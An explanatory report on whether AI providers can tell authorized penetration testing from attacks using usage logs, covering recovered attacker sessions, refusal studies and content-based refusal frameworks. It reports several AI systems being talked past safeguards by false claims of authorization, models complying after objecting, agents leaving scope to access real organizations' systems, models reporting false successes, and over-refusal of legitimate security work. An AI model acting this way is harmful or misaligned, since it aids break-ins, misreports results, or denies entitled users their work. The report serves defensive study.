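# Telling authorized penetration testing apart from attack in AI usage logs

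## What a penetration test is, and what a provider's logs contain

A penetration test is an authorized, simulated attack on a computer system, requested by the system's owner (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Hackers or Hallucinators?*). The testers, usually an outside firm, try to break in much as a criminal would, then report how they did it so that the owner can repair the weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. Companies buy these tests as an ordinary commercial service, partly to satisfy rules such as the payment-card industry's security standard. A full test typically costs between $2,500 and $50,000, and about 71% of projects have to fit into a week.

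Testers and criminals now both use AI models for parts of this work. The company that offers such a model to customers (the provider) therefore receives very similar requests from the two groups, which it records in a usage log. The provider assists a break-in if it mistakes an attacker for a tester, and it withholds a useful tool from people who find weaknesses for a living if it makes the opposite mistake. How much the log can help the provider tell them apart depends on what a test consists of and what the log contains.

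### From contract to report

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. During planning, the owner's managers approve the test, the owner and the testers write down its goals and rules, and nobody touches the target.

*Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide by practising testers, separates what testers may attack from how they may do it. The first part lists network addresses, domain names, and start and end dates. The second part is the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as "detailed guidelines and constraints" that the parties settle before a test begins. These rules cover matters such as working hours, the lies testers may tell staff, and the handling of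 sensitive data. Scope, in the wide sense, includes both parts and means the systems, methods and dates that an authorization covers. The customer then signs a permission-to-test document, and under PTES, testers must not start without it.

Authorization is permission to test a system, given by someone entitled to give it. Much of the trouble is in establishing who is entitled. A customer's list of addresses may include a machine that belongs to someone else, such as a hospital or a government agency (the examples in PTES). A customer also cannot give permission on behalf of the cloud company that hosts its servers, so testers may need that company's consent too. According to both guides, testers should check who owns each address before they begin.

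In the next phase, discovery (or reconnaissance), the testers collect host names, employee names and software versions, scan for machines that respond, and compare what they find with databases of known flaws. In the attack phase they try to exploit those flaws. A first success rarely gives full control, so they look for ways to raise their privileges, install more tools, and use the compromised machine to reach others on the same network. Each newly reached machine starts another round of discovery. NIST says this often involves real attacks on real systems, with tools that attackers commonly use.

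Some of a careful tester's habits differ from an attacker's. PTES advises proving access to sensitive records without opening them, for instance by taking a screenshot of a database's structure. Testers also keep written logs and send the owner's staff periodic reports. The final report describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends fixes.

Two related practices make authorized testing harder to tell apart from attack. A red team simulates a particular kind of adversary, often without telling the defenders, because the client wants to know whether anyone will notice. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. A bounty programme authorizes anyone who follows its published rules, so an honest participant may have no individual contract to show.

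### Permission as the legal line

The main US computer-crime provision, *Title 18, § 1030* of the U.S. Code, often called the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Exceeding authorized access means using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one is not entitled to. Neither phrase refers to a technique, so the same act, such as guessing a password, can be paid work while a contract is in force and a federal crime after it ends.

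Anthropic makes the same distinction in a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. According to the post, valid tests include breaking in by unexpected means, escalating privileges and writing exploits, and the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The choice of tools does not separate testers from attackers either. The intruders in a 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude had obtained open-source penetration-testing tools, including network scanners and password crackers, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

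### The Dallas County courthouse

Even people at the scene can find it hard to establish whether a penetration test is authorized. In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado security firm, to test the security of its buildings and computer systems. The contract let the testers impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but barred them from forcing doors open or subverting alarms, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). Early on September 11, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, found a door at the Dallas County courthouse unlocked. They shut it so that it locked, then worked the latch with a plastic cutting board. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police.

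They carried a letter that described the job and listed the phone numbers of state employees who could confirm it. Deputies called some of the employees and seemed satisfied. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that six officers checked their authorization and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and decided that using a tool on the door had breached the contract. One person listed on the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. The two men were charged with burglary and possessing burglary tools, and spent nearly 24 hours in jail before being released on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass, and announced on January 30, 2020 that they had dropped them.

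Much of the argument afterwards was over who could have given permission. Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The court administration said it had not hired Coalfire for "forced entry", although the contract seemed to plan break-ins at that courthouse, according to a September story by the Associated Press (2019). A law firm that the courts brought in found the contract ambiguous about entry after business hours and unclear on whether the courts' authority reached beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, according to an October story by the Associated Press (2019). Coalfire's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that his firm had not known that the state owned some things and the county others.

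The testers sued, and on January 21, 2026 they settled. According to their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the defendants agreed to pay $600,000 in return for dismissal of the suit. The two men see the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorized from the first day. They may well be right, but the settlement did not decide who was entitled to permit the test.

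### What a usage log holds

The deputies in Iowa had a letter, two men to question and phone numbers to ring. A provider has the records its own service produces. The exact fields vary from one provider and product to another, but the main kinds are these:

| Part of the log | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The customer's requests, with any explanations and files | Whether the explanations are true |
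| Outputs | The model's answers, including code | Whether anyone used them |
| Tool calls | Commands the model issued through connected software, and the results | Who owns the machine at the other end |
| Timing | When requests arrived, and how fast | Whether the dates fall within a contract |
| Network addresses | Where the connection seems to come from | Who is behind a shared or relayed connection |
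| Payment and identity data | The name, email, company or card on the account | Whether that person is the one typing |

For security work, the tool calls are usually the most informative part of a log. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server where an attacker had installed two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker often typed only vague instructions, and Claude filled in the gaps by looking up exposed services, writing exploit code and checking that the access worked. A reviewer who saw only the prompts in sessions like these would miss most of the attack.

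A model's statement that it has broken into something is weak evidence of a break-in. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source AI penetration-testing systems on practice targets, where finding a hidden string called a flag proves success, and 8 of the 13 reported a false flag on at least one target. The results its tools returned are better evidence.

The log does not contain the contract or the owner's consent. A customer can paste an authorization letter into a prompt, but anyone could have written that text. Often the log does not identify the target either. NIST suggests that testers check who owns a public address by looking it up in a registry, but for a rented server the lookup may return only the hosting company. Many tests take place inside a client's network, where machines have private addresses that thousands of organizations reuse, so an outsider cannot identify the owner from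 the address. Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs.

### Five cases

Logs full of attack technique can come from at least five situations, and the right response differs between them.

An honest tester has authorization and stays within scope. DeMercurio and Wynn fit this description by their own account, but the sheriff would have disagreed.

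An attacker who claims to be a tester has no authorization to support the claim. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation the company detected in September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) reported that the group posed as a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing and broke its attacks into small tasks that looked innocent one at a time.

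An approved customer is a person or organization that the provider has vetted for security work it blocks by default. Such a customer can still misuse that access. For example, an employee of a vetted testing firm could point the model at a company that never hired the firm. The account name and the vetting would both be correct, but nobody would have authorized testing that company.

When an account is hijacked, someone else uses a genuine customer's login, session or API key (the secret string that lets software use the model on the customer's bill). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity platform. The account details in such a log belong to the customer whose access was stolen.

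The fifth case is an authorized test in which the AI agent leaves the scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar incidents. During tests of Claude models' own hacking ability, a model reached the internet on three occasions and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems each time. These were evaluations, not paid tests for a client, but here too the people involved meant the work to stay inside a practice environment. Logs are most useful in this case because the tool calls record what the agent did, regardless of what anyone intended. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing the transcripts.

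The same person can also do both authorized testing and attacks. An extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. Even from a genuine bounty record, a provider could have learned little about the rest of that account's activity.

### How providers act on what they see

A classifier is an automated system that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and blocked, or flags them for review. A working classifier blocks a request to write ransomware and allows a request to fix a known bug. Many security requests are hard to sort because they are dual-use, meaning they serve both defenders and attackers.

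A real-time block is a refusal imposed before or while the model answers. Anthropic intends to block exploit development on Claude Fable 5 in this way until it can better limit access to "known good actors".

A false positive is legitimate work that a provider flags or blocks as an attack, such as a student's question about a famous old vulnerability that gets refused. Anthropic accepts some false positives on purpose. It sets the classifier to block requests that are probably harmless, a range it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Refusing an honest tester who asks for an exploit is also a false positive, because the work is legitimate, even though the classifier worked as designed. Any published error rate therefore depends on whether the graders judged the request or the requester's permission. What a given rate means in practice also depends on the base rate,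 the share of attackers among those checked.

In offline review, software or people examine usage logs after the fact. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. A large provider cannot read all its logs by hand. Peng and colleagues needed more than 15 researchers and four months to work through about 1,500 logs, and those researchers did not have to determine whether the target's owner had agreed.

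A false negative is an attack that the provider does not flag. The attacker in the OALABS case got past most of the agents' guardrails with little effort, and each harmful request that went through without a flag was a false negative. Providers have more trouble counting these than false positives, because a blocked customer may complain, while a missed attack is often discovered only in other ways, such as when researchers recover the sessions from a server.

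## The view that logs cannot show permission

A penetration test imitates an attack, so a good test should leave nearly the same trail as a real attack. Some security researchers conclude that a usage log cannot settle whether the user had permission, because the system's owner gives or refuses permission outside the log.

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a review of how testers and criminals had used large language models (LLMs), argues in one paragraph that ethical and criminal hackers use identical techniques. Happe and Cito, one of whom had worked as a penetration tester for 13 years, add that the target's reaction does not separate the two groups either, because defenders in a red-team exercise do not know that the attack is a drill. They accept that the effect on the target differs, since a tester hands over a report and a criminal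 does damage. But they see no use for this difference in detection, because it has no bearing on the earlier operations, which a provider has to judge if it wants to prevent a break-in.

The same paper describes a safeguard that continuously compares an AI agent's reasoning with the user's stated goal and raises an alarm if the two diverge. This can catch an agent that departs from the goal, but not a user who lies about it. If a user falsely claims to be testing a company's network, the safeguard raises no alarm when the agent breaks in, because the agent is doing what the user asked.

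The argument is easier to assess when put in terms of probability. A reviewer starts with some odds that an account belongs to an attacker, and after reading the log should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(this log, if the user is an attacker) ÷ P(this log, if the user is an authorized tester)

If attackers and testers scan, exploit and collect passwords in the same way, the ratio for those entries is 1, and the reviewer's odds do not change. More entries of the same kind do not help, so a provider could not solve the problem by keeping longer logs or building a better classifier. But that conclusion requires a ratio of 1 for the whole log, and Happe argues this only for technique and the target's awareness. A log also contains what users say about their purpose, what they ask for once they are inside, and what they want to hide. If attackers differ from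 testers in any of these, the ratio moves away from 1.

### A red team that nobody hired

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) describes an attacker who claimed throughout the recovered sessions to be running a red team. The attacker had taken over a server that belonged to a friend of the lab and was using it to attack others. The owner copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. It held the prompts, the commands, the models' internal reasoning and a note of each time a safeguard stopped a request. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

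In more than 1,000 sessions, the safeguards stopped Claude nine times and Codex once. That count is very low for 14 break-ins, though it probably slightly understates how often the models refused. Codex also turned down some requests outright, including scans of live targets without authorization, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft Campaign*. The safeguards also blocked the OALABS researchers several times while they were using Claude to build a tool for sorting the attacker's sessions.

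The attacker presented every request as part of an authorized engagement. When a request was blocked, he softened it and stressed the authorization again, which usually worked. Help Net Security reports that Claude drafted a file labelled "PENTEST-REPORT" for each target he breached, explaining how he had gained access. The researchers had already noticed the resemblance between attacks and penetration tests when they studied a leaked playbook from the Conti ransomware gang. In many cases, they write, the only thing that separates a red-team exercise from a ransomware incident is "who pays for the report", which a provider's log does not show.

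An editor's note in the OALABS report goes further. Its writer, Sergei, is a professional reverse engineer, someone who takes software apart to find out what it does. Sergei doubts that humans, let alone language models, can tell legitimate red-teaming from real hacking, and opposes tighter safeguards that would block more honest work.

This is a professional's judgement, and the report does not test it. A test would give reviewers a mix of logs from hired testers and criminals, and count how often they classified them correctly. The OALABS team did not face that task, because they knew before opening the first file that the server's owner had not let the attacker in. The case is therefore good evidence that the story worked on two models, but much weaker evidence of how an alert human would have judged the same sessions.

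### What a claim of permission was worth

Other recovered logs suggest that the attacker's success with an unsupported story was not unusual. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published a study of prompt histories and project files from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

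The attackers needed little skill to get past refusals. Talos found that an unverified claim to own the equipment was enough "in many circumstances". Labelling the work a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest (a game in which players break into practice systems) also often worked. Talos describes individual cases and gives neither a total nor a success rate.

In one case, a person asked for a tool to flood computers with traffic, supposedly to test the protection on a home network. The model began to object when later messages suggested that the person already controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then it had built the basic tool. In another case, a bulk emailer wanted to write to millions of people as if they had accounts with his site. The model objected that some of them had never signed up, but reversed its assessment when he answered that they were former members. File names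 already in the log pointed to other companies' customers, which was evidence against his claim, but the model supplied its own innocent explanation for them.

The attackers who breached Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 also began with a false claim, telling Claude they were pursuing a bug bounty, according to Claims Journal (2026). Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), a post by the Israeli firm that found the conversations, reports that Claude at first declined to fully carry out the requests. Within about 40 minutes the attackers had passed themselves off as a legitimate penetration tester. They went on to enter 1,088 prompts, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions…*.

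Gambit counts nine affected institutions and the identity and tax records of 195 million people. But the national electoral institute told reporters that it had found no breach in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attackers' requests, but according to Hackread's summary of Gambit's technical report, OpenAI's models turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports.

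Stating authorization has not helped honest users either. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned event where students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim from the prompts that had it, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so most of the gap seems to come from the claim itself. Students may also have mentioned authorization more often when they were asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely.

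The criminals used different models from these, so the two findings cannot be combined into one error rate. Together, though, they suggest that a statement of authorization is very weak evidence, because it is easy to type and both criminals and legitimate testers have reason to do so. Even Talos, which had the files, had difficulty determining whether people doing bug-bounty or red-team work had a client or had made one up to get past the safeguards. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to serve people who do this work for a living.

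### Signs that a job was not a test

The same logs also contain things an honest tester would seldom write. In the OALABS sessions, the clearest example was talk of money. The "PENTEST-REPORT" files included dollar estimates of what the harvested data could bring in. In one session the attacker, describing the task as security research, asked Claude to estimate the ransom value of information from several victims and received a ranking of the companies titled "Goldmine". Help Net Security reports that Claude and Codex raised most of their blocks in this phase, and often correctly identified that a real red team was unlikely to be selling stolen data. The attacker still eventually got a list of ways to make money, including extortion, selling access and stealing funds directly. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any.

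This partly fits Happe's argument. The difference in impact was real, and it showed up last, after the company had lost its data. But there were at least 14 companies, and Claude wrote one of these reports for each successful target. A reviewer who caught the first report could probably have closed the account before some of the later break-ins.

Near the start of the Mexican case, the attackers instructed Claude to delete logs and command history. Claude objected that "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions" and added that a real bounty hunter has to document those actions for the report, according to the transcript quoted by Claims Journal. The attackers then changed their approach and Claude went along, but it kept questioning the legitimacy of the work and asking for evidence of authorization throughout the campaign, as Gambit's Eyal Sela explains in Live Science's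 *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government…*. The campaign ran from December to mid-February. Anyone at the provider who had read those sessions in the first days would have found grounds for suspicion in Claude's answers.

Sometimes the target contradicts the operator's explanation. One Chinese-speaking operator in the Talos study repeatedly described the work as a capture-the-flag contest. The addresses in the tool calls were enough to show that this was false, because they belonged to live streaming services, including surveillance-camera platforms. The operator wanted to watch the feeds without an account or a subscription, and the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions.

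Each of these signs can also appear in honest work. Talos found a workspace for a private engagement on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform. The instruction file listed which hosts were in and out of scope, ruled out certain kinds of flaw, and required evidence for every finding. The output included more than 40 documented findings, each with a draft submission, and Talos judged that this "appeared to be a legitimate researcher". The file also listed the bounty for each class of flaw, from $100–$150 up to $1,200–$1,600, and the user ranked the work by payout. A filter that looked for dollar figures would flag this person along with the extortionist. A reviewer would have to notice whether the money was to come from the system's owner or from a buyer of stolen data.

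Hiding can also be innocent, as it is in many red-team exercises. An attack on the wrong machine doesn't prove bad faith either. Happe cites an experiment in which researchers told models to attack only a lab network, and some attacked systems the instructions had expressly forbidden.

In the Talos study, a Brazilian operator's 64 sessions contain signs of both authorized testing and attack. Work on a staging copy of an application, spreadsheets of tests, and a security report attributed to a security company suggest a consultant. But the sessions also include a run of about 1.9 million password guesses against a website's login, and the operator tested passwords against a shared server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. The model refused to run an exploit against one live website without written authorization, but in other sessions active attacks followed a short claim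 of ownership. Talos does not say whether the operator was a careless consultant or one who also attacked other people's systems on the side, and the sessions fit either explanation.

The view is therefore half right. A reviewer who has only the log can hardly ever become confident that a user is an authorized tester, because an attacker who has seen a proper scope document can write one. But the reviewer can sometimes become confident that a user is an attacker, since hardly any honest tester asks how much ransom a client's data would bring. That can be enough for a provider to close an account, which does not require a court's standard of proof.

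To confirm permission, someone has to look outside the log. Some models in the Talos study asked users for outside evidence. When one user wanted to test a company's infrastructure, the model asked for the web address of a bounty programme or a written scope. A reviewer can look up a published programme and compare its rules with the commands in the log. A private contract can't be looked up, so the provider would have to contact the client. Even the client's confirmation may not settle the question, as the Iowa courthouse case showed. In practice, the models' requests for evidence often had little effect, because some users only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty.

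### The limits of recovered logs

All of these attackers left their files where strangers could find them. The one in the OALABS case had even asked Claude to help edit a résumé with his full name, location and education on it, and the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. People this careless are probably also careless about discussing ransom with a model. A more disciplined attacker could use the AI only for the technical work and handle the sale elsewhere, leaving little in the log beyond the part that Happe's argument covers. So talk of money probably reveals attackers less often than these cases suggest.

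Logs from an attacker's machine may understate what providers notice, because they record real-time blocks but not the provider's offline review. Ten blocks in a thousand sessions would look the same whether the provider flagged the account within a day or never did. In the Mexican case, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Claims Journal. This suggests that outsiders drew its attention to at least part of the campaign, though the company may have had suspicions of its own. In the OALABS case, the Claude installation had belonged to a software developer who used it for website design. The attacker broke into his host on February 2, 2026 and copied the installation two weeks later. If the developer's login came with the copy, Anthropic's records would show an account that had been used for web design and was suddenly being used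 to break into companies.

The models were also older. OALABS Research says the models in its case were at least one generation behind the frontier, and the Mexican attackers used GPT-4.1 alongside Claude. Anthropic told reporters that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes probes that can disrupt misuse.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how a cover story affects more recent models. It used 50 tasks built on vulnerable software, some safe to help with and some risky, and added a sentence to the prompt saying that the user was carrying out a penetration test for a client, was a student, was a company's security engineer or was benchmarking models. The added context made little difference for three of the five models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model). Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without it, but helped with fewer of the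 safe ones, 37.0% to 50.7% with a story compared with 53.4% without. GPT-5.6 Terra was the only model whose refusals of risky requests changed much. It refused 54.5% of them without a story and 20.8% to 50.6% with one, depending on the story.

With most of these models, a false claim of authorization helps an attacker less than it did in the recovered logs. This does not mean that the models have become better at recognizing real authorization. On the full benchmark of 430 tasks, five of the seven closed models refused every request for an exploit or for a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw). They also refused between 28% and 62% of the requests that Saebo and colleagues count as safe. Providers' filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. A tester with a signed contract would get the same refusal as an attacker. Providers who had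 accepted that logs cannot show permission would behave in much the same way, judging the request instead.

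## The view that the request matters more than the requester

A provider that cannot find out who has permission can instead decide what its model should produce for anyone who asks, because a working exploit does the same thing whether a tester or a thief runs it. The provider has to weigh the damage an answer could do against how much it would help defenders.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) develops this view in the most detail. Most of the team is at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the work. They argue that a stated purpose is a poor basis for refusal because attackers can hide theirs. In their main example, three frontier models were asked to take a set of cloud credentials, search all of an organization's storage for files whose names suggested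 passwords or keys, copy those files elsewhere, and clear the past day's activity logs. The models refused when an openly malicious introduction came before the request and complied when it did not, although the requested actions were identical.

A small calculation shows why the content of a request might be enough to go on. Suppose a share p of the people who send a particular request are attackers. An answer is worth B, on average, to each honest sender, and adds H, on average, to the harm each attacker does. Answering does more good than harm when

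(1 − p) × B > p × H

If one sender in a thousand is an attacker, refusing makes sense only when the harm of answering an attacker is more than 999 times the benefit of answering a legitimate user. A user's claim of authorization hardly changes the probability that they are an attacker, as the recovered logs showed. But the harm and benefit depend mostly on what the answer would contain, which the provider can examine.

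### Five properties of a request

Linder and colleagues' framework amounts to a set of rough estimates of the terms in this inequality, though they do not write the inequality itself. The framework has five properties, and the last column of the table gives their experts' scores for the cloud-storage request.

| Property | What it measures | Lowest and highest category | Cloud-storage request |
|---|---|---|---|
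| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none; full or near-full automation | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user means to attack | Negligible; critical to catastrophic | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer displays | Non-expert; expert with 10 or more years' experience | Low to moderate |
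| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's defences | Negligible; essential | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users send such a request | Extremely rare; extremely common | Low |

Requests about the same private codebase can differ in how much they contribute to an attack. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing exploits for those flaws is a meaningful contribution. If the model also finds vulnerable targets and runs the exploits against them, it does nearly all the work. The cloud-storage request scored as meaningful because the model would carry out the central steps of the theft rather than only explain how such thefts work.

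Risk covers how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon the victim would notice. The experts rated the cloud-storage request as medium risk because stolen keys can open other systems. Its complexity is fairly low, since searching for file names is routine cloud administration. Complexity matters because an answer that anyone could find with a web search adds little to an attacker's abilities. It also affects the benefit to defenders, because a difficult answer can give an inexperienced defender skills they would otherwise have to hire someone for.

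The defensive benefit was limited because only an occasional audit or incident response would involve anything similar. The expected frequency was also low because honest administrators seldom search every storage location for passwords and then clear the logs.

A provider still has to decide which scores should lead to a refusal. Linder and colleagues offer three policies as illustrations without recommending any. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse the cloud-storage request. Of nine sample combinations of scores, the most permissive policy allows eight and the strictest allows one. The team concedes that the strictest would block a good deal of useful defensive work, such as reviewing a company's domain-name settings and suggesting safer ones.

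The scores separate requests that older classification schemes group together. Two nearly identical prompts ask how to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK puts both under the same technique. Linder's experts gave the Windows request lower risk and complexity and a higher expected frequency, because many administrators need startup scripts and because antivirus software would probably catch a malicious one.

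In another pair of requests, one is to copy a company's customer records to an outside server without the usual approval, and the other is to build a tool that tests the company's own API gateway, the entry point for outside software, against well-known attacks. The two have identical scores except that the tool takes expert skill, so a policy that puts enough weight on complexity could allow the copying and refuse the tool. This has some logic, since a thief with the database password hardly needs an AI model to copy records, but the provider would be helping with the request that looks much more like a crime.

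Despite its name, the framework also takes some account of the requester. Expected frequency is a judgement about the people who send a type of request, and Linder and colleagues treat a low frequency as a weak sign of malice. But this is an estimate of p for everyone who sends the request, regardless of what a particular user says about themselves.

### How the team tested it

Linder and colleagues built the framework by looking for counterexamples. Security experts wrote prompts that they considered benign, dual-use or malicious, then scored them on candidate properties while ignoring any stated purpose. Whenever two prompts had the same scores but a reasonable policy might treat them differently, the team revised a definition or added a property. It stopped when it could find no obvious counterexample.

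This is a sensible way to choose properties, but it does not measure how well they work. Nobody tested a policy built on the framework on new requests to count the attacks it would allow and the honest work it would refuse. The team claims in the paper's abstract that the approach resolves inconsistencies in how frontier models behave. But the experts were told to ignore the introduction to each prompt, so their scores were bound to be the same with and without it. This does not show whether a classifier could ignore it as reliably, and the team leaves automatic scoring to later work.

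The experts mostly agreed on contribution, but they disagreed over whether extracting data from a Windows network's account database takes the skill of an apprentice or of a practitioner, and their views on frequency depended on where each had worked. Linder and colleagues suggest estimating frequency from collected data instead. Providers are well placed to supply this data because their usage logs record how often each kind of request arrives, although the logs can't show how many senders were honest.

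The framework is also limited because it scores one prompt at a time. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign split its work into small tasks, many of which would probably have scored low on contribution. Linder and colleagues therefore consider scoring single prompts necessary but insufficient, and want providers to add checks that cover many prompts together.

### Anthropic's four categories

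Anthropic used similar reasoning for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The company trained its classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, which it describes with long lists of examples.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software, removing stolen data | Block |
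| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, exploit development, privilege escalation | Block until the company has better controls on who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Patching, secure coding, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

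The prohibited activities all offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. This criterion resembles Linder's weighing of offensive against defensive value, and it does not depend on who is asking. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits, such as techniques for evading detection, but blocks these anyway because of the harm they can do.

For finding vulnerabilities, the category depends on what other models can do. If widely available models could find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find and fix it. If only a top expert could, the request counts as high-risk. The threshold for high-risk therefore rises as other models improve. Anthropic makes the same point about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find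 Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but today it would give an attacker nothing because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Anthropic deliberately blocks a range of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, which mostly falls in the low-risk category. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, because a minor trick that gets a user slightly past the classifier will probably unlock only something in the margin.

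When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the system usually passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user about the switch, according to The Hacker News (2026). A false positive therefore gives someone debugging ordinary code a somewhat weaker answer. A tester who wants an exploit may do worse, since Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards.

### Why Anthropic blocked penetration testing for everyone

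Anthropic classifies penetration testing as high-risk because it imitates real attacks, and a classifier that examines requests cannot establish whether the work is authorized. The company could have used information from outside the request, but its program for vetting security users was still pending when Fable 5 launched on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Because it could not offer these abilities only to vetted users, it withheld them from everyone. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has allowed approved organizations to do authorized penetration testing with some of its other models.

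The blocking also covered more than breaking in. The Hacker News describes a classifier aimed at offensive work in general, including reconnaissance and moving from one machine to another. Such work makes up most of a penetration test, apart from the contract and the report.

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government put export controls on it. Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By the company's own standard, the answers had given an attacker nothing new. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block the prompting technique, accepting that the classifier would flag more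 harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

So a provider's judgement of a request depends on both how much harm the answer could do and what a government will tolerate. An exploit written by a famous new model attracts attention even when an older model could have written it.

### Monitors that give credit for a claim of permission

Some automated checks do consider what users say about themselves. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, studied whether training a language model on one classification task improves its performance on others. One task was to decide whether to block a request for help with hacking. The classifier's instructions count stated or implied authorization, such as a mention of a client or of the user's own system, towards allowing the request. They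 count the absence of any stated authorization towards blocking it, along with a named target, an interest in avoiding detection, and complete exploit code.

An honest tester who names the client's server and doesn't think to mention the contract gives two reasons to block the request. An attacker who invents a client removes one of those reasons and adds a reason to allow it. Neither change depends on whether the server's owner agreed to the test.

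The training data could not have corrected this. A language model wrote more than 53,000 short conversations from invented characters and scenarios, and it was told to avoid grey areas in the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each conversation on points such as unauthorized access and legitimate intent, and filtering left 46,623. None of the conversations involved a real contract or client, so the grader had only the text to go by. A classifier trained on them can learn how claims of permission are worded, but it has no examples from which to learn whether a convincing claim is true.

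Martin and Roger also trained their classifier to withstand prompt injection, meaning text that someone inserts to manipulate the classifier. This helped against similar manipulation elsewhere, but it would not help against a lie about a client, because the classifier would be following its instructions when it counted the false claim.

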